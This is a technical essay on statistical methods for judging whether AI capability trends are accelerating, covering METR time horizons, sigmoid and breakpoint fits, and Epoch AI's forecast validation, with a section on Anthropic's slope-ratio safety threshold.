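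Thomas Kwa of METR replied to the first version of *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* that METR had data going back to GPT-2 in 2019. He expected most of the curved shapes to fit those years poorly, and guessed that a straight line and a slightly accelerating power law would fit the whole range best. After the updated post added the older models, the scores differed by only about 3 points. The data still had a visible bend that was hard to fit with a single smooth curve. Korenblit, a data science student, later fitted a line with an abrupt change of slope in early 2024 and found that it fit only slightly better than a straight line.

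The item-response model also has weaknesses. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) warn in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* that AI benchmark data often differ from the human test data that the standard methods are meant for. An exam usually has many more students than questions, whereas METR has far more tasks than models. The reanalysis also treats the human working times as exactly known, which makes all its intervals too narrow, according to the post. Korenblit added uncertainty about these times and found that assuming much noisier estimates for untimed tasks did not change the results much.

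Replies also disputed the post's claim that METR's horizons at 80% success are about ten times too long. The post reasoned that tasks of equal length vary in difficulty, and the hardest ones pull average success down. Kwa answered that METR's curve already averages over such tasks. Barry, a statistician who works with METR, had built a similar Bayesian model, and his 80% horizons for recent models were about twice METR's. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) suggests that the 80% figures may be about 20% too low. The tenfold claim is therefore doubtful, and even if it were right, it would affect the forecast less than the shape of the curve does. In the post's own results for 80% success, the correction delays the date when the straight line reaches a 125-year horizon by 20 months, while switching to the quadratic brings that date forward by 34 months.

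### A sigmoid and its ceiling

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argued that METR's data support a plateau about as well as continued exponential growth. They took the 15 models that METR classed as state of the art, the latest from November 2025, and fitted a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that levels off at a ceiling:

$$h(t) = \frac{\gamma}{1+e^{-\delta(t-t_0)}}.$$

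Here $h$ is the horizon, $\gamma$ the ceiling, $\delta$ the steepness and $t_0$ the inflection point, after which the curve starts to flatten. METR's original paper placed the inflection point far in the future. Ge and colleagues put it on 6 June 2025, eight months before their paper appeared.

At $t = t_0$ the formula gives $h = \gamma/2$, so the ceiling is twice the value of $h$ on this date. On METR's older task suite, tdo lists 92 minutes for o3, from April 2025, and 110 minutes for xAI's Grok 4, from July. Interpolating between them gives about 103 minutes on 6 June, so the ceiling is about 206 minutes, or 3.4 hours.

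Before the paper came out, METR had already estimated Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes on the same suite, above that ceiling, although the interval started at 1 hour 49 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6 followed in February 2026 with about 12 hours. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, warns that the interval for Opus 4.6 is too wide to show whether the apparent acceleration is real or a statistical artefact. METR then estimated Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more.

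These later values come from the larger suite, on which GPT-5's horizon is 214 minutes rather than 137. Scaling the fitted sigmoid's ceiling by the same ratio gives about 5.4 hours. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 just reaches down to that level, but the estimate for Claude Mythos Preview is about three times as high. The sigmoid therefore did not describe the later growth. Ge and colleagues had not offered it as a forecast. They wrote that they aimed to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, and that continued exponential growth was also plausible.

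### Why the sigmoid seemed to fit so well

Ge and colleagues compared the curves by their mean squared error on the horizons themselves. The errors must be in minutes, because if they were in hours, even the best curve would typically miss by more than five hours, when every horizon was under three hours. The last column of the table gives the square root of the mean squared error.

| Curve | What the fit matched | Mean squared error | Typical miss (min) |
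|---|---|---|---|
| Single sigmoid | Horizons in minutes | 27.37 | 5 |
| Two sigmoid components | Results on individual tasks | 203.69 | 14 |
| METR's exponential | Logarithms of the horizons | 339.93 | 18 |
| Two spline components (flexible curves) | Results on individual tasks | 511.80 | 23 |
| Two exponential components | Results on individual tasks | 2,874.67 | 54 |

The single sigmoid has an advantage because its parameters minimise squared error in minutes, the same measure the table uses to rank the curves. METR's exponential minimises squared error in the logarithm of the horizon, where missing by a factor of two counts equally at any length. In minutes, a 10% error on a 160-minute horizon adds 1,600 times as much squared error as a 10% error on a 4-minute one. The ranking therefore depends almost entirely on the last few models.

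The worst result in the table also shows how much the fitting criterion matters. The curve with two exponential components becomes a single exponential like METR's if its reasoning component is set to zero, so it could have matched METR's error. Its error is instead more than eight times as large because it was fitted to a different criterion. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that comparing the curves this way is unfair.

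The sigmoid looks much worse on a logarithmic axis. Its growth rate there, $\delta(1-h/\gamma)$, falls from the start and has halved by the inflection point, so a single sigmoid cannot reproduce the shortening of METR's doubling times since 2024. As a rough illustration, a sigmoid with a ceiling of 206 minutes and an inflection on 6 June 2025 can be set to pass through 40 minutes when OpenAI's o1 came out in December 2024. Its value on GPT-4's release date is then about 22 seconds, whereas METR's estimate is about 4 minutes. The error is less than 4 minutes on a linear axis but about 3.5 doublings on a logarithmic one.

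Scoring every curve on a log scale would favour METR's exponential in the same way. It is fairer to test the curves on results that came after they were fitted, as Epoch AI did with eight candidate curves.

A ceiling is also hard to estimate early. Far below the ceiling, the sigmoid is almost exactly $\gamma e^{\delta(t-t_0)}$, an exponential. Doubling $\gamma$ and moving $t_0$ later by $0.693/\delta$ leaves this expression unchanged, so a low ceiling reached soon and a high one reached later fit early data almost equally well. Any estimate of the ceiling depends on a slight bend in the newest values. The failure of the 3.4-hour ceiling is therefore little evidence about whether horizons will level off at some much higher value.

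### Two sigmoids multiplied together

Ge and colleagues also proposed a reason to expect a plateau. In their second model, capability is a base component, which grows with larger models and more data, multiplied by a reasoning component, which enters only with reasoning models. Each component follows its own sigmoid, with a fitted inflection at 21 November 2024 for the base component and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. On this view, reasoning sustained growth as the base component flattened, and further growth will require another breakthrough once reasoning flattens too.

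A product of evenly spaced sigmoids provably grows exponentially at first, then more and more slowly as each component levels off, until it reaches a plateau. On a logarithmic axis, such a product can only slow down. The fitted model can also accelerate, because its reasoning component is absent before OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024. The proof therefore supports the eventual plateau but does not explain the faster growth after 2024. The plateau follows from the assumption that every component is a sigmoid and that no new one appears.

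This model's projection stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026, so results from early 2026 hardly test it. In this model, the reasoning component is halfway to its ceiling on 6 June 2026 and the base component is more than halfway, so the horizon can rise less than fourfold after that date. According to Faisal, METR's November 2026 update found that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could complete tasks that take people about a working week. If horizons have doubled every 3.6 months since June and continue to do so, they will exceed the fourfold limit in January 2027.

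## What a linear slope reports when the trend changes regime

A growth rate can also change at a definite date, called a breakpoint, perhaps because developers adopted a new training method. The slope of a single line fitted across a breakpoint mixes the rates from before and after it, and the mixture depends on the estimator and on how much of the series comes after the break.

### Jumps, kinks and curves

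Suppose a time horizon has been growing by 2 doublings a year. It could then jump by one doubling and continue at the old rate. It could also bend, with the rate rising from 2 to 3 doublings a year and no jump (a kink). Or it could start to accelerate smoothly, with the rate rising by 2 doublings a year each year. The table shows how far the horizon would be above the old line, in doublings:

| Time since the change | Jump | Kink | Smooth acceleration |
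|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 1 year | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 18 months | 1.00 | 1.50 | 2.25 |
| 2 years | 1.00 | 2.00 | 4.00 |

A single score above the old trend line isn't enough to distinguish a one-time jump from a lasting rise in the slope. Anthropic faced this problem with its own version of the capability index. According to a comment quoting the company on the LessWrong post *Over eight months of progress in two*, the index rose by about 13.6 points a year across the eight record-setting models up to Claude Opus 4.6. Claude Mythos Preview then scored 5.8 points above that line, or about five months of growth at the old rate. Claude Opus 4.7, released later, scored only 1.0 point above the line, but it belongs to a different class of model, so its score doesn't show whether the extra growth had stopped.

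A kink is especially hard to distinguish from smooth acceleration. Suppose growth rises from 2 to 4 doublings a year halfway through a three-year series. The best-fitting quadratic differs from this path by a root mean square of only about 0.11 doublings. With independent errors of half a doubling, an analyst would need about 170 evenly spaced models to have an 80% chance of detecting the kink, even if its date were known. No time-horizon series is close to that size, so it is unsurprising that Korenblit's line with a break in 2024 fitted METR's data only slightly better than a straight one.

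### The blind spot of the Theil–Sen slope

The Theil–Sen slope can stay at the old rate long after a trend changes. Suppose the models are evenly spaced and free of noise, and that a share $p$ of the period comes after the break. Two models from before the break always give the old slope, and if the rate has risen, every other pair gives a higher one. The median therefore stays exactly at the old slope as long as pairs from before the break are the majority, which lasts until $p$ reaches 29.3%. This threshold equals the breakdown point because the same count of pairs determines both, so models released since the break are discounted as bad data would be. For example, if 15 of 20 models came out before the break, the estimate is still the old slope, because 105 of the 190 pairs lie entirely in the old regime.

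Least squares has no such blind spot, although it also responds slowly. Adding up its weights over the new regime gives that regime a total weight of $3p^2-2p^3$, which is 21% when $p$ is 29.3%. The next table uses the two slopes that Ho and colleagues found before and after April 2024, 0.352 and 0.689 capability units a year:

| Share of the period after the break | Theil–Sen slope | Least-squares slope |
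|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.352 | 0.361 |
| 20% | 0.352 | 0.387 |
| 29.3% | 0.352 | 0.422 |
| 40% | 0.446 | 0.471 |
| 50% | 0.521 | 0.521 |
| 60% | 0.595 | 0.570 |
| 70.7% | 0.689 | 0.619 |

Once the new regime covers more than half the period, the Theil–Sen slope is closer to the new slope than the least-squares slope is. It reaches the new slope when the new regime covers 70.7% of the period, because pairs with both points after the break then become the majority. At that point, least squares still gives the old regime a fifth of the weight.

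The blind spot lasts 41% as long as the old regime, so a longer history before the break makes it longer. In an evenly spaced series starting in January 2023, a break in April 2024 would stay hidden for about six months. If the series started in January 2019, the same break would stay hidden for about 26 months, until mid-2026. When releases are uneven, the blind spot depends on the share of models released since the break rather than the share of time, so a burst of new releases ends it sooner.

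Noise weakens this result. The slopes from the old regime scatter around 0.352, half of them below it, while most of the other slopes are higher. Fewer than half of all slopes are therefore below 0.352, so the median tends to rise above it as soon as the new regime begins. With little noise, the rise is tiny. If the noise is large compared with the change, the expected Theil–Sen slope approaches the least-squares slope, because most slopes near the median then come from widely separated pairs. But with that much noise, an estimate of 0.42 instead of 0.352 could easily be due to chance.

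The same insensitivity is useful when the level jumps but the rate stays the same. A jump of one doubling halfway through a three-year series adds 0.5 doublings a year to the least-squares slope. Without noise, the Theil–Sen slope does not change if the numbers of models before and after the jump differ by more than the square root of the total. With 36 models, any split more uneven than 21 to 15 meets this condition. A gap between the two estimates can therefore come from a jump in level, which leaves the Theil–Sen slope correct, or from a recent kink, which the Theil–Sen slope does not yet reflect.

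### The starting date decides the rate

Analysts often deal with a suspected break by starting the fit later. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the doubling time more than halves between the longest window and the shortest. The last column of this table extrapolates each rate for a year from Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of 320 minutes:

| Models included | Doubling time, new task suite (days) | 95% interval | Doubling time, old task suite (days) | Horizon one year later (hours) |
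|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196.5 | not given | 195.8 | 19 |
| Since 2023 | 130.8 | 107–161 | 165.3 | 37 |
| Since 2024 | 88.6 | not given | 108.9 | 93 |

The fit since 2019 uses old-suite values for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 because METR did not retest those models. Growth is faster on both suites when the fit starts later, so the new tasks strengthened the pattern after 2023 but did not create it. A kink would produce this pattern, but so would smooth acceleration, because each later window leaves out more of the slow early growth.

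Different windows can also give quite different rates when the underlying rate hasn't changed. If a series has a constant rate, evenly spaced models and independent errors, the slope over the later half has eight times the variance of the slope over the whole. For nested least-squares fits, the variance of the difference between the two slopes is the difference of their variances, here seven times that of the whole-series slope. The standard deviation of the difference is therefore $\sqrt7$, or about 2.6, times the whole-series standard error, and the later-half slope falls outside the whole-series 95% interval about 46% of the time. The rate since 2024 is outside METR's interval for the rate since 2023, but given how often this happens by chance, it is weak evidence of a change.

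An analyst who looks at the data and then starts the line where the points begin to look steep is partly selecting for noise that steepens the slope, so the estimate is probably too high. The reported interval is centred on that estimate and is calculated as if the window had been fixed in advance, so it leaves out the uncertainty about where to start.

*METR time horizons now 10x/year*, a LessWrong post, points out that METR's original 2025 report had already suggested a speed-up in 2024, to a doubling every three to five months, based on only six data points. METR's 2024 start date is therefore not simply a choice made after the fact. The post treats the January 2026 figures as confirmation, but the new fit still includes the models from 2024 that prompted the suggestion. A cleaner test would use only models released after the original report. Four of the six example models qualify (o3,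 Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5), and their least-squares doubling time is 136 days. With so few models over seven months, the 95% interval runs from no growth to a doubling every 67 days, so they can neither confirm nor refute the faster rate.

A start date is easier to defend if it comes from outside the series, such as the release date of the first reasoning model. An analyst who has to choose the date from the data needs a method that accounts for the search over possible dates.

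### Searching for a break

The usual method is segmented regression, which fits

$$y = a + bt + c\,\max(0,\,t-\tau),$$

where $\tau$ is the breakpoint, $b$ the slope before it and $b+c$ the slope after it. For a given $\tau$ this is an ordinary least-squares fit. The analyst tries every plausible $\tau$ and keeps the one with the smallest sum of squared residuals. The two lines meet at the breakpoint, so this version allows a kink but no jump. Fitting separate lines on each side allows both.

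The broken line always fits at least as well as the straight one, because it has more parameters. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) therefore adds a penalty for each parameter:

$$\text{BIC} = n\ln\frac{\text{RSS}}{n} + k\ln n,$$

where RSS is the sum of squared residuals, $n$ the number of models and $k$ the number of parameters, including the break date. The analyst chooses the curve with the lowest BIC. This penalty treats the date like any other parameter, although searching over many dates can give the curve more freedom to follow noise than one ordinary parameter would. BIC can therefore favour breaks too readily in short series.

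The Chow test compares one line with two separate lines split at a date chosen in advance. Its statistic is

$$F = \frac{(\text{RSS}_1-\text{RSS}_2)/2}{\text{RSS}_2/(n-4)},$$

where $\text{RSS}_1$ comes from the single line and $\text{RSS}_2$ from the pair. A large $F$ means that splitting the series removes much more error than two extra parameters usually would. If the date is unknown, the analyst can calculate $F$ at each candidate date and take the largest value, which is a Chow scan.

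Ordinary F tables don't apply to that largest value. They show how often $F$ exceeds a given threshold at one date fixed beforehand, and the largest of a dozen values will exceed it more often. The analyst can use a bootstrap instead, adding resampled residuals to the single line to generate many series without a break. The analyst then repeats the entire scan on each series and counts how often the largest $F$ is at least as high as the one from the real series. This still assumes that the residuals are independent.

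### A break in one measure but not established in another

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) ran such a scan on how well AI systems plan machine-learning experiments. In each of eight tasks, the model under test proposes experiments and interprets the results, while a separate AI system, the same for every model, writes and runs the code. Each run has 40 hours on one graphics processor. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, and their best attempt on each task is the baseline.

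The study uses two measures. The compute multiplier compares how much computing time the expert and the model need to reach the same score, so a model that needs half the time has a multiplier of 2. The performance multiplier compares their final scores, regardless of computing time. The trends cover 17 frontier models from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 5.5.

For the compute multiplier, the largest $F$ was 26.5 (bootstrap p < 0.001), at the release of GPT-5.2 on 11 December 2025. The doubling time was 14.0 months before that date (95% interval 6.6 to 54) and 3.0 months after it (1.7 to 5.0). For the performance multiplier, the largest $F$ fell on the same date but was 7.2 (bootstrap p = 0.12), so Jaffe and Sherburn kept a single trend for that measure, with a doubling time of 14.6 months.

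The ordinary $F$ tables can be badly misleading for this second result. With 17 models and a break date fixed in advance, an $F$ of 7.2 has a p-value of about 0.008, which would look like strong evidence of a break. Allowing for the search for a break date raises the p-value fifteenfold. BIC doesn't guard enough against a spurious break here either. With the break date and the second line counted as three extra parameters, BIC favours the break by about 19 for the compute multiplier and by about 4 for the performance multiplier.

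A p-value of 0.12 does not establish that the performance trend stayed constant. A steady rise in final scores can also produce a rapid rise in the compute multiplier, because when an expert's score improves slowly late in a run, a model that scores slightly higher may have reached the expert's final score many hours earlier. So the break is evidence that models have become faster at reaching expert-level results, but much weaker evidence that their best results have begun improving faster.

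The faster rate for computing time is fairly robust. GPT-5.2 had a multiplier of 0.28, compared with 0.12 for Claude Opus 4.5, which came out 17 days earlier, so part of the change looks like a jump. But when Jaffe and Sherburn forced the two lines to meet, the median doubling time after the break was 2.5 months, slightly shorter than with separate lines. Dropping the two newest models lengthened the median only to 3.0 months, although the share of resampled datasets with a break fell to 82%, compared with at least 91% in their other checks.

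The date of the change is less certain than the change itself. Across resamples of the tasks and runs, the scan placed the change at 11 December 2025 in only 48% of cases and at the release of GPT-5.4 in 20%. Their interval of 1.7–5.0 months includes this uncertainty because they repeated the search in every resample. With the date fixed, the interval would have been 2.3–4.8 months.

A faster rise in general capability explains at most part of the break. Plotted against the Epoch Capabilities Index instead of release date, the compute multiplier doubled every 15.7 index points before GPT-5.2 and every 4.6 points after it (bootstrap p = 0.003), so each index point after GPT-5.2 came with a larger gain on these tasks. This could reflect a real change in research skill, or a difference between what the index and these eight tasks measure.

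### A simple alarm and its false positives

Ho and colleagues used a simpler rule on their capability index. They fitted a line with one breakpoint to the frontier models, estimated the breakpoint's date as part of the fit, and divided the later slope by the earlier one. If the ratio exceeded a threshold, they counted that as detecting an acceleration.

To test this rule, Ho and colleagues simulated models whose true capability was known. In a typical simulation, capability rose by about 0.55 units a year, with random noise, and then rose faster from the start of 2027, while the difficulty of new benchmarks kept rising at the old rate. Each simulated model took a random quarter of the 30 benchmarks, and they discarded scores close to 0 or 100%. They estimated capabilities from the remaining scores alone, as with real models.

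With moderate noise, the rule detected a doubling of the rate within two to three months if all models accelerated. Raising the noise from half to four times the baseline level made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. The size of the acceleration mattered surprisingly little. The rule detected a fourfold speed-up only slightly faster than a twofold or eightfold one.

But the rule also raised many false alarms. In simulations without acceleration, it reported acceleration 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the observation window. This is likely because the rule uses only the ratio of the slopes and not their standard errors. A breakpoint near the end leaves a short later segment with a very uncertain slope, and the search can select the date where noise makes the ratio largest.

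The probability of an acceleration after an alarm depends on how likely one was beforehand. Suppose the rule detects every real acceleration and gives a false alarm in 38% of the other cases. An alarm then raises a prior probability of 10% to only 23%, and a prior of 50% to 72%. Ho and colleagues recommend using the rule, together with other evidence, to flag possible accelerations for further investigation.

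On the real data, the best breakpoint was April 2024, where the slope rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year. This 1.95-fold change is just below their detection threshold of 2, so it did not count. Adding the sparse data from before 2023 reduced the estimated change to about 1.7-fold and moved the date to mid-2024. They note that METR's suggested change from a doubling every seven months to one every four is a similar speed-up, of 1.75 times.

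The estimate is plausible, but false alarms are so common that the ratio is hard to judge without an interval or a p-value. The fit also compares a kink only with a straight line, so it cannot show that progress changed abruptly rather than gradually. A bootstrap like the one in *TasteVal* would be a more informative test of the same data.

### Acceleration as a safety threshold

Anthropic uses this slope ratio in the safety assessments it publishes in system cards, the documents that describe a model's capabilities and risks. Its policy sets a threshold for automated AI research. According to the system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, a model crosses this threshold if it fully substitutes for Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if there is "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress for reasons probably related to automated research. In practice, Anthropic looks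 for a sustained doubling in the pace of progress that is attributable to AI.

Anthropic introduced the slope ratio in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview. It calculates its own version of the capability index from public and internal benchmarks, takes each model's best-scoring configuration, and keeps only Anthropic models that advance the company's frontier. It then fits one line on each side of a breakpoint and divides the later slope by the earlier one. It does this three times, using each of the three models before the latest release as the breakpoint.

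For Claude Mythos Preview, the ratio was between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on the breakpoint. A range this wide is expected when the later slope depends on so few models. The newest score was also uncertain, because few benchmarks in the data were hard enough for the model. Anthropic also refitted the index at each past release date, using only the data available then, to check whether every new release looks like a break when it first appears.

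Although two-thirds of this range or more lies above 2, Anthropic concluded that the threshold had not been crossed, because the slope does not show what caused the change. It gave four reasons:

- Interviews with the staff involved attributed the identifiable gains to human research, without significant help from AI.
- The slope reflects how Claude Mythos Preview was made, so any AI contribution would have come from earlier models.
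- Staff estimated that the model made them about four times as productive (a geometric mean), but Anthropic calculated that doubling overall progress would take a gain about ten times larger, since research also needs computing power.
- Early claims that the model had made major research contributions on its own turned out, on closer inspection, to be smaller or different from what people first thought.

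The argument about timing and the distinction between individual productivity and overall progress are both sound. The explanation for the measured change relies most on evidence from interviews, which outsiders cannot check. Anthropic acknowledges that this is the evidence it is least able to substantiate publicly, though it gave external reviewers more detail. The slope ratio is therefore a reason to investigate, and the decision depends on judgements about causes.

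The definition of a frontier model also affects the result. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5 an index of 162.1, its highest so far, but did not count it as a frontier model because the score was statistically indistinguishable from the 161.3 of Claude Mythos 5. The slope ratio therefore stayed the same. This choice did not hide a faster rise, because Claude Opus 5 came out about six weeks after Claude Mythos 5, and a gain of 0.8 points in that time is about 6 or 7 points a year, roughly half the old rate.

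In September 2026, Anthropic reported an index of 161.98 for Claude Mythos 5.1, above the historical line but roughly on the trend since Claude Mythos Preview. If the steeper slopes estimated for that earlier model had continued, the index would have risen by at least 5 points between June and September. The scores were nearly level, which fits a jump better than a lasting change in slope of that size. But their intervals are 8 to 11 points wide, Anthropic recalculates the whole index for each report, and its August risk report describes two more models that it does not plan to release.

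## Which trend shapes have predicted later results

The BIC penalises extra parameters, but it still scores each curve on the data used to fit it. A more direct test of prediction is to fit each curve to the early part of a series and measure its errors on the later part.

### Fitting to the past and scoring on the future

Expanding-window validation repeats this test at successive cutoff dates. The analyst fits every curve to the data up to the cutoff, records its errors on the data that follow, then adds the next observation to the fitted data and repeats the process. The curve with the smallest average error ranks first. Each forecast uses only data up to its cutoff, whereas leaving out points at random would let later points help predict earlier ones.

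In Epoch AI's September 2026 ECI data, 13 reasoning models each set a new record, starting with OpenAI's o1-mini in September 2024. As a small example, the table compares a straight line and a quadratic fitted to the scores of the first five, six and seven of these models. Errors are root mean squares in index points. The last two columns give the errors for the record-setting models of the next six months.

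| Last model in the fit | Line, past error | Quadratic, past error | Line, next six months | Quadratic, next six months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-pro (June 2025) | 1.0 | 0.7 | 1.8 | 3.9 |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.4 | 2.7 |
| GPT-5 Pro (October 2025) | 1.1 | 0.7 | 1.1 | 4.9 |

The quadratic fits past scores better than the line in every round, but it predicts later scores less accurately. The index jumped by 6 points between o1-mini and o1 and then rose more slowly, so the quadratic bends downwards. When fitted to scores up to GPT-5 Pro, the quadratic predicts 151.3 for March 2026 and the line predicts 156.8. GPT-5.4 Pro scored 158.6 that month.

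These three rounds provide less evidence than three separate tests would, because their test periods overlap. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, is in all three periods. The index values also date from September 2026 and include revisions based on later results, which a forecaster in 2025 would not have had.

### Eight curves on four measures

Epoch AI applied this method in April 2026 to find out whether AI progress had accelerated. It used four measures:

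- the ECI, extended back to March 2022 with an older estimate for GPT-3.5
- the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon
- a mathematics index built from the individual questions of several benchmarks, with a difficulty and a slope for each question
- an index built in a similar way from WeirdML V2, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning tasks, after correcting its scores for guessing and for ceilings below 100%.

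It fitted eight curves to each measure, with $t$ in years since the first observation:

| Curve | Formula | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | $a + bt$ | Constant rate |
| Reasoning split | Separate lines for reasoning and other models | Level and rate can both differ |
| Piecewise line | A line with at most one breakpoint, chosen by BIC | Rate can change once |
| Log-augmented line | $a + t(b + c\ln t)$ | Accelerates very gradually |
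| Quadratic | $a + bt + ct^2$ | Rate rises steadily |
| Power law | $a + b(t+t_0)^p$, with $p>1$ | Accelerates |
| Exponential | $a + be^{ct}$ | Rate grows by a constant percentage |
| Hyperbolic | $a + b/(t_0-t)$ | Becomes infinite at $t_0$ |

Epoch AI did not allow the quadratic or the log-augmented line to bend downwards. Under that constraint, the quadratic in the small example above would have become a straight line and avoided the large errors. None of the eight curves is S-shaped, so the study compares steady growth with acceleration and does not test for a plateau.

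The first fits used data up to January 2024 for METR's horizons, June 2024 for the ECI, September 2024 for mathematics and January 2025 for WeirdML. This gave each curve at least four or five points. Epoch AI calculated the error for the next observation alone and for all observations within 3, 6, 9 and 12 months. It chose six months as the main measure in advance, because a longer window would have left too few dates to test.

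### How release dates can look like progress

The choice of data points can also make a trend appear to accelerate, so Epoch AI prepared each series in four ways. The first was a frontier series. The second kept the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whether or not they set a record. The third used the best score available on each day, and the fourth used daily values from straight lines drawn between successive records.

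The third version is sensitive to how often developers release models. Suppose capability rises steadily by 10 points a year, and every six months a developer releases a model that matches it. The best available score stays flat between releases, so it trails capability by 2.5 points on average. With monthly releases, it trails by only 0.4 points. If releases went from six-monthly to monthly over two years, the best available score would gain an extra 2.1 points, or about one point a year, even though capability had not sped up.

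Interpolating between records removes this lag. But unless the fitted data end on a release date, the last few interpolated values depend on a model released later, which makes the test less strict.

Frequent releases can also distort the scoring, because a month with five new models counts five times as much as a month with one. So for the two series of individual models, Epoch AI calculated the errors both per release and per day. Its main conclusions were the same for all four versions of the data.

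### Two lines did better than one

Separate trends for reasoning models and other models predicted later results best across the ECI, METR's time horizons and the mathematics index. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved about two to three times as fast as other models. Several of the accelerating curves also predicted well on each measure, so Epoch AI considers the acceleration well supported but the exact growth rate uncertain.

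In its September 2026 update, Epoch AI estimates that reasoning models gain 14 points a year on the ECI and other models gain 6. When o1-mini came out, the trend line for reasoning models was 4.7 points above the line for other models, which is about nine months of growth at the slower rate.

This jump may explain why an earlier analysis by Epoch AI placed the ECI's speed-up in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models. If two lines have to meet at the breakpoint, they can only follow a jump by starting to rise before it, which moves the estimated date earlier. Fitting the lines separately avoids this problem.

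WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single line predicted it best. Epoch AI suggests this is because models get only five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools, a setting developers have not focused on in recent training. The series also has only about a year of data before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed a change.

Progress can be fast without accelerating. *WeirdML Time Horizons* converts the benchmark's results into human working time and finds that this horizon doubled about every five months, from 24 minutes for GPT-4 to 38 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. This series may also have jumped when reasoning models arrived. The horizon rose from 1.9 hours for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 to 6.2 hours for o1-preview three months later, and the two 95% intervals do not overlap. From o1-preview to Claude Opus 4.6, it doubled more slowly, about every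 six and a half months.

Epoch AI checked how stable each ranking was by deleting one release at a time or, in the daily series, one continuous tenth of the data at a time. Any curve that beat the original winner in at least 5% of these deletions joined the set of best-performing curves. In a series of 20 or fewer releases, one deletion is at least 5% of the total, so deleting a single release can be enough to add a curve to the set. Epoch AI describes the check as approximate and does not present it as a formal test.

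The agreement between the three accelerating measures is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the ECI and the mathematics index share some benchmarks, including FrontierMath. All three concentrate on programming and mathematics, where reinforcement learning works well because computers can check the answers. Epoch AI warns that other skills may not have sped up, and METR's November 2026 results give this some support. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

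### A split known before the test

Expanding-window validation keeps later data from affecting a curve's parameters, but the analyst still uses hindsight to choose which curves to compare. This gave the reasoning split an advantage. By April 2026, people in the field knew that reasoning models had appeared in September 2024 and had done unusually well. An analyst making the same comparison in early 2024 would have had no reason to include that split.

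The split did not become useful as soon as the first reasoning models appeared. A line requires at least two points, and the second record-setting reasoning model, o1, came out in December 2024. The line through o1-mini and o1 rises by 23 points a year and predicts an ECI of 157 for August 2025, when GPT-5 scored 150. By June 2025 the line could be fitted to five models, and its error over the next six months had fallen to 1.8 points.

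The piecewise line is a fairer comparison, because its breakpoint has to come from the data available at each cutoff. It did not do best across the three measures. The split's success is therefore good evidence that the trend changed when reasoning models arrived, but it does not show that anyone could have predicted that change or could predict the next one.

### The forecast from September 2024

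To test what a forecaster would have missed, Ho and colleagues fitted a line to the frontier models available at the start of September 2024 and extended it over the following year. They deliberately chose the least favourable date, just before reasoning models appeared. The line slightly underestimated the models that followed, and every one that advanced the frontier was a reasoning model.

How far such a forecast falls short depends heavily on the first model in the fit. In Epoch AI's September 2026 data, a line through the record-setting models from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet rises by 2.3 points a year and gives a score of 131 for the day GPT-5 came out, which is 19 points too low. Adding Meta's LLaMA-65B, which came out 18 days before GPT-4 and scores 109.7, raises the slope to 9.3 points a year and the forecast to 140. Epoch AI now starts its trend with GPT-4, which it considers the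 first model in the dataset that was at the frontier, and that choice gives the larger miss of 19 points.

Ho and colleagues' late-2025 forecast can also be checked. They expected the frontier to keep rising by 0.55 of their capability units a year, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 0.67. The gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 is 0.84 of these units, or 20 ECI points, so one unit is about 24 ECI points. That makes the forecast about 13 ECI points a year, with an interval from 11 to 16.

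### The faster line since 2024

The ECI rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year. This rate is at the top of the interval from Ho and colleagues and slightly above the 15 points a year that Epoch AI had estimated for the period after April 2024. But if the 90% interval for GPT-6 Astra is as wide as the one for Claude Fable 5, about 3 points either way, the rate could be anywhere from 13 to 19 points a year.

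Epoch AI fitted its trend line for reasoning models to records up to 9 June 2026, so only later models can test it. For 3 September, when GPT-6 Astra came out, the line gives 165.3, with a 90% prediction interval from 162.0 to 170.8. GPT-6 Astra scored 1.7 points above the line, well inside the interval. For mid-November, the line gives about 168, with an upper limit of about 174. That month, according to thezvi's blog post *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 reached 173.4 and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was second with 169.8. Claude Fable 5.2 was more than four months ahead of the trend but still just inside the interval.

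The scores have therefore roughly followed a straight line, but this is a weak test. If the rate had doubled to 28 points a year after 9 June, the expected score in mid-November would have been about 174, at the interval's upper limit, so the test would have missed about half of such accelerations. A slowdown would also have been hard to see at first, because the interval applies only to the next record-setting model. A pause between records does not count against the trend, however long it lasts. No model set a record between 9 June and 3 September, and by late August the best score was 2.5 points below the line.

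The rate may also have risen again since late 2025. A line through the six record-setting reasoning models before October 2025 has a slope of 14.0 points a year, and one through the seven from then until June 2026 has a slope of 18.3. The difference is about two standard errors if the errors are independent. Part of it comes from GPT-5 Pro, the first model in the later group, which scored unusually low for its date. Without that model, the later slope is 17.3 and the difference is about one and a half standard errors.

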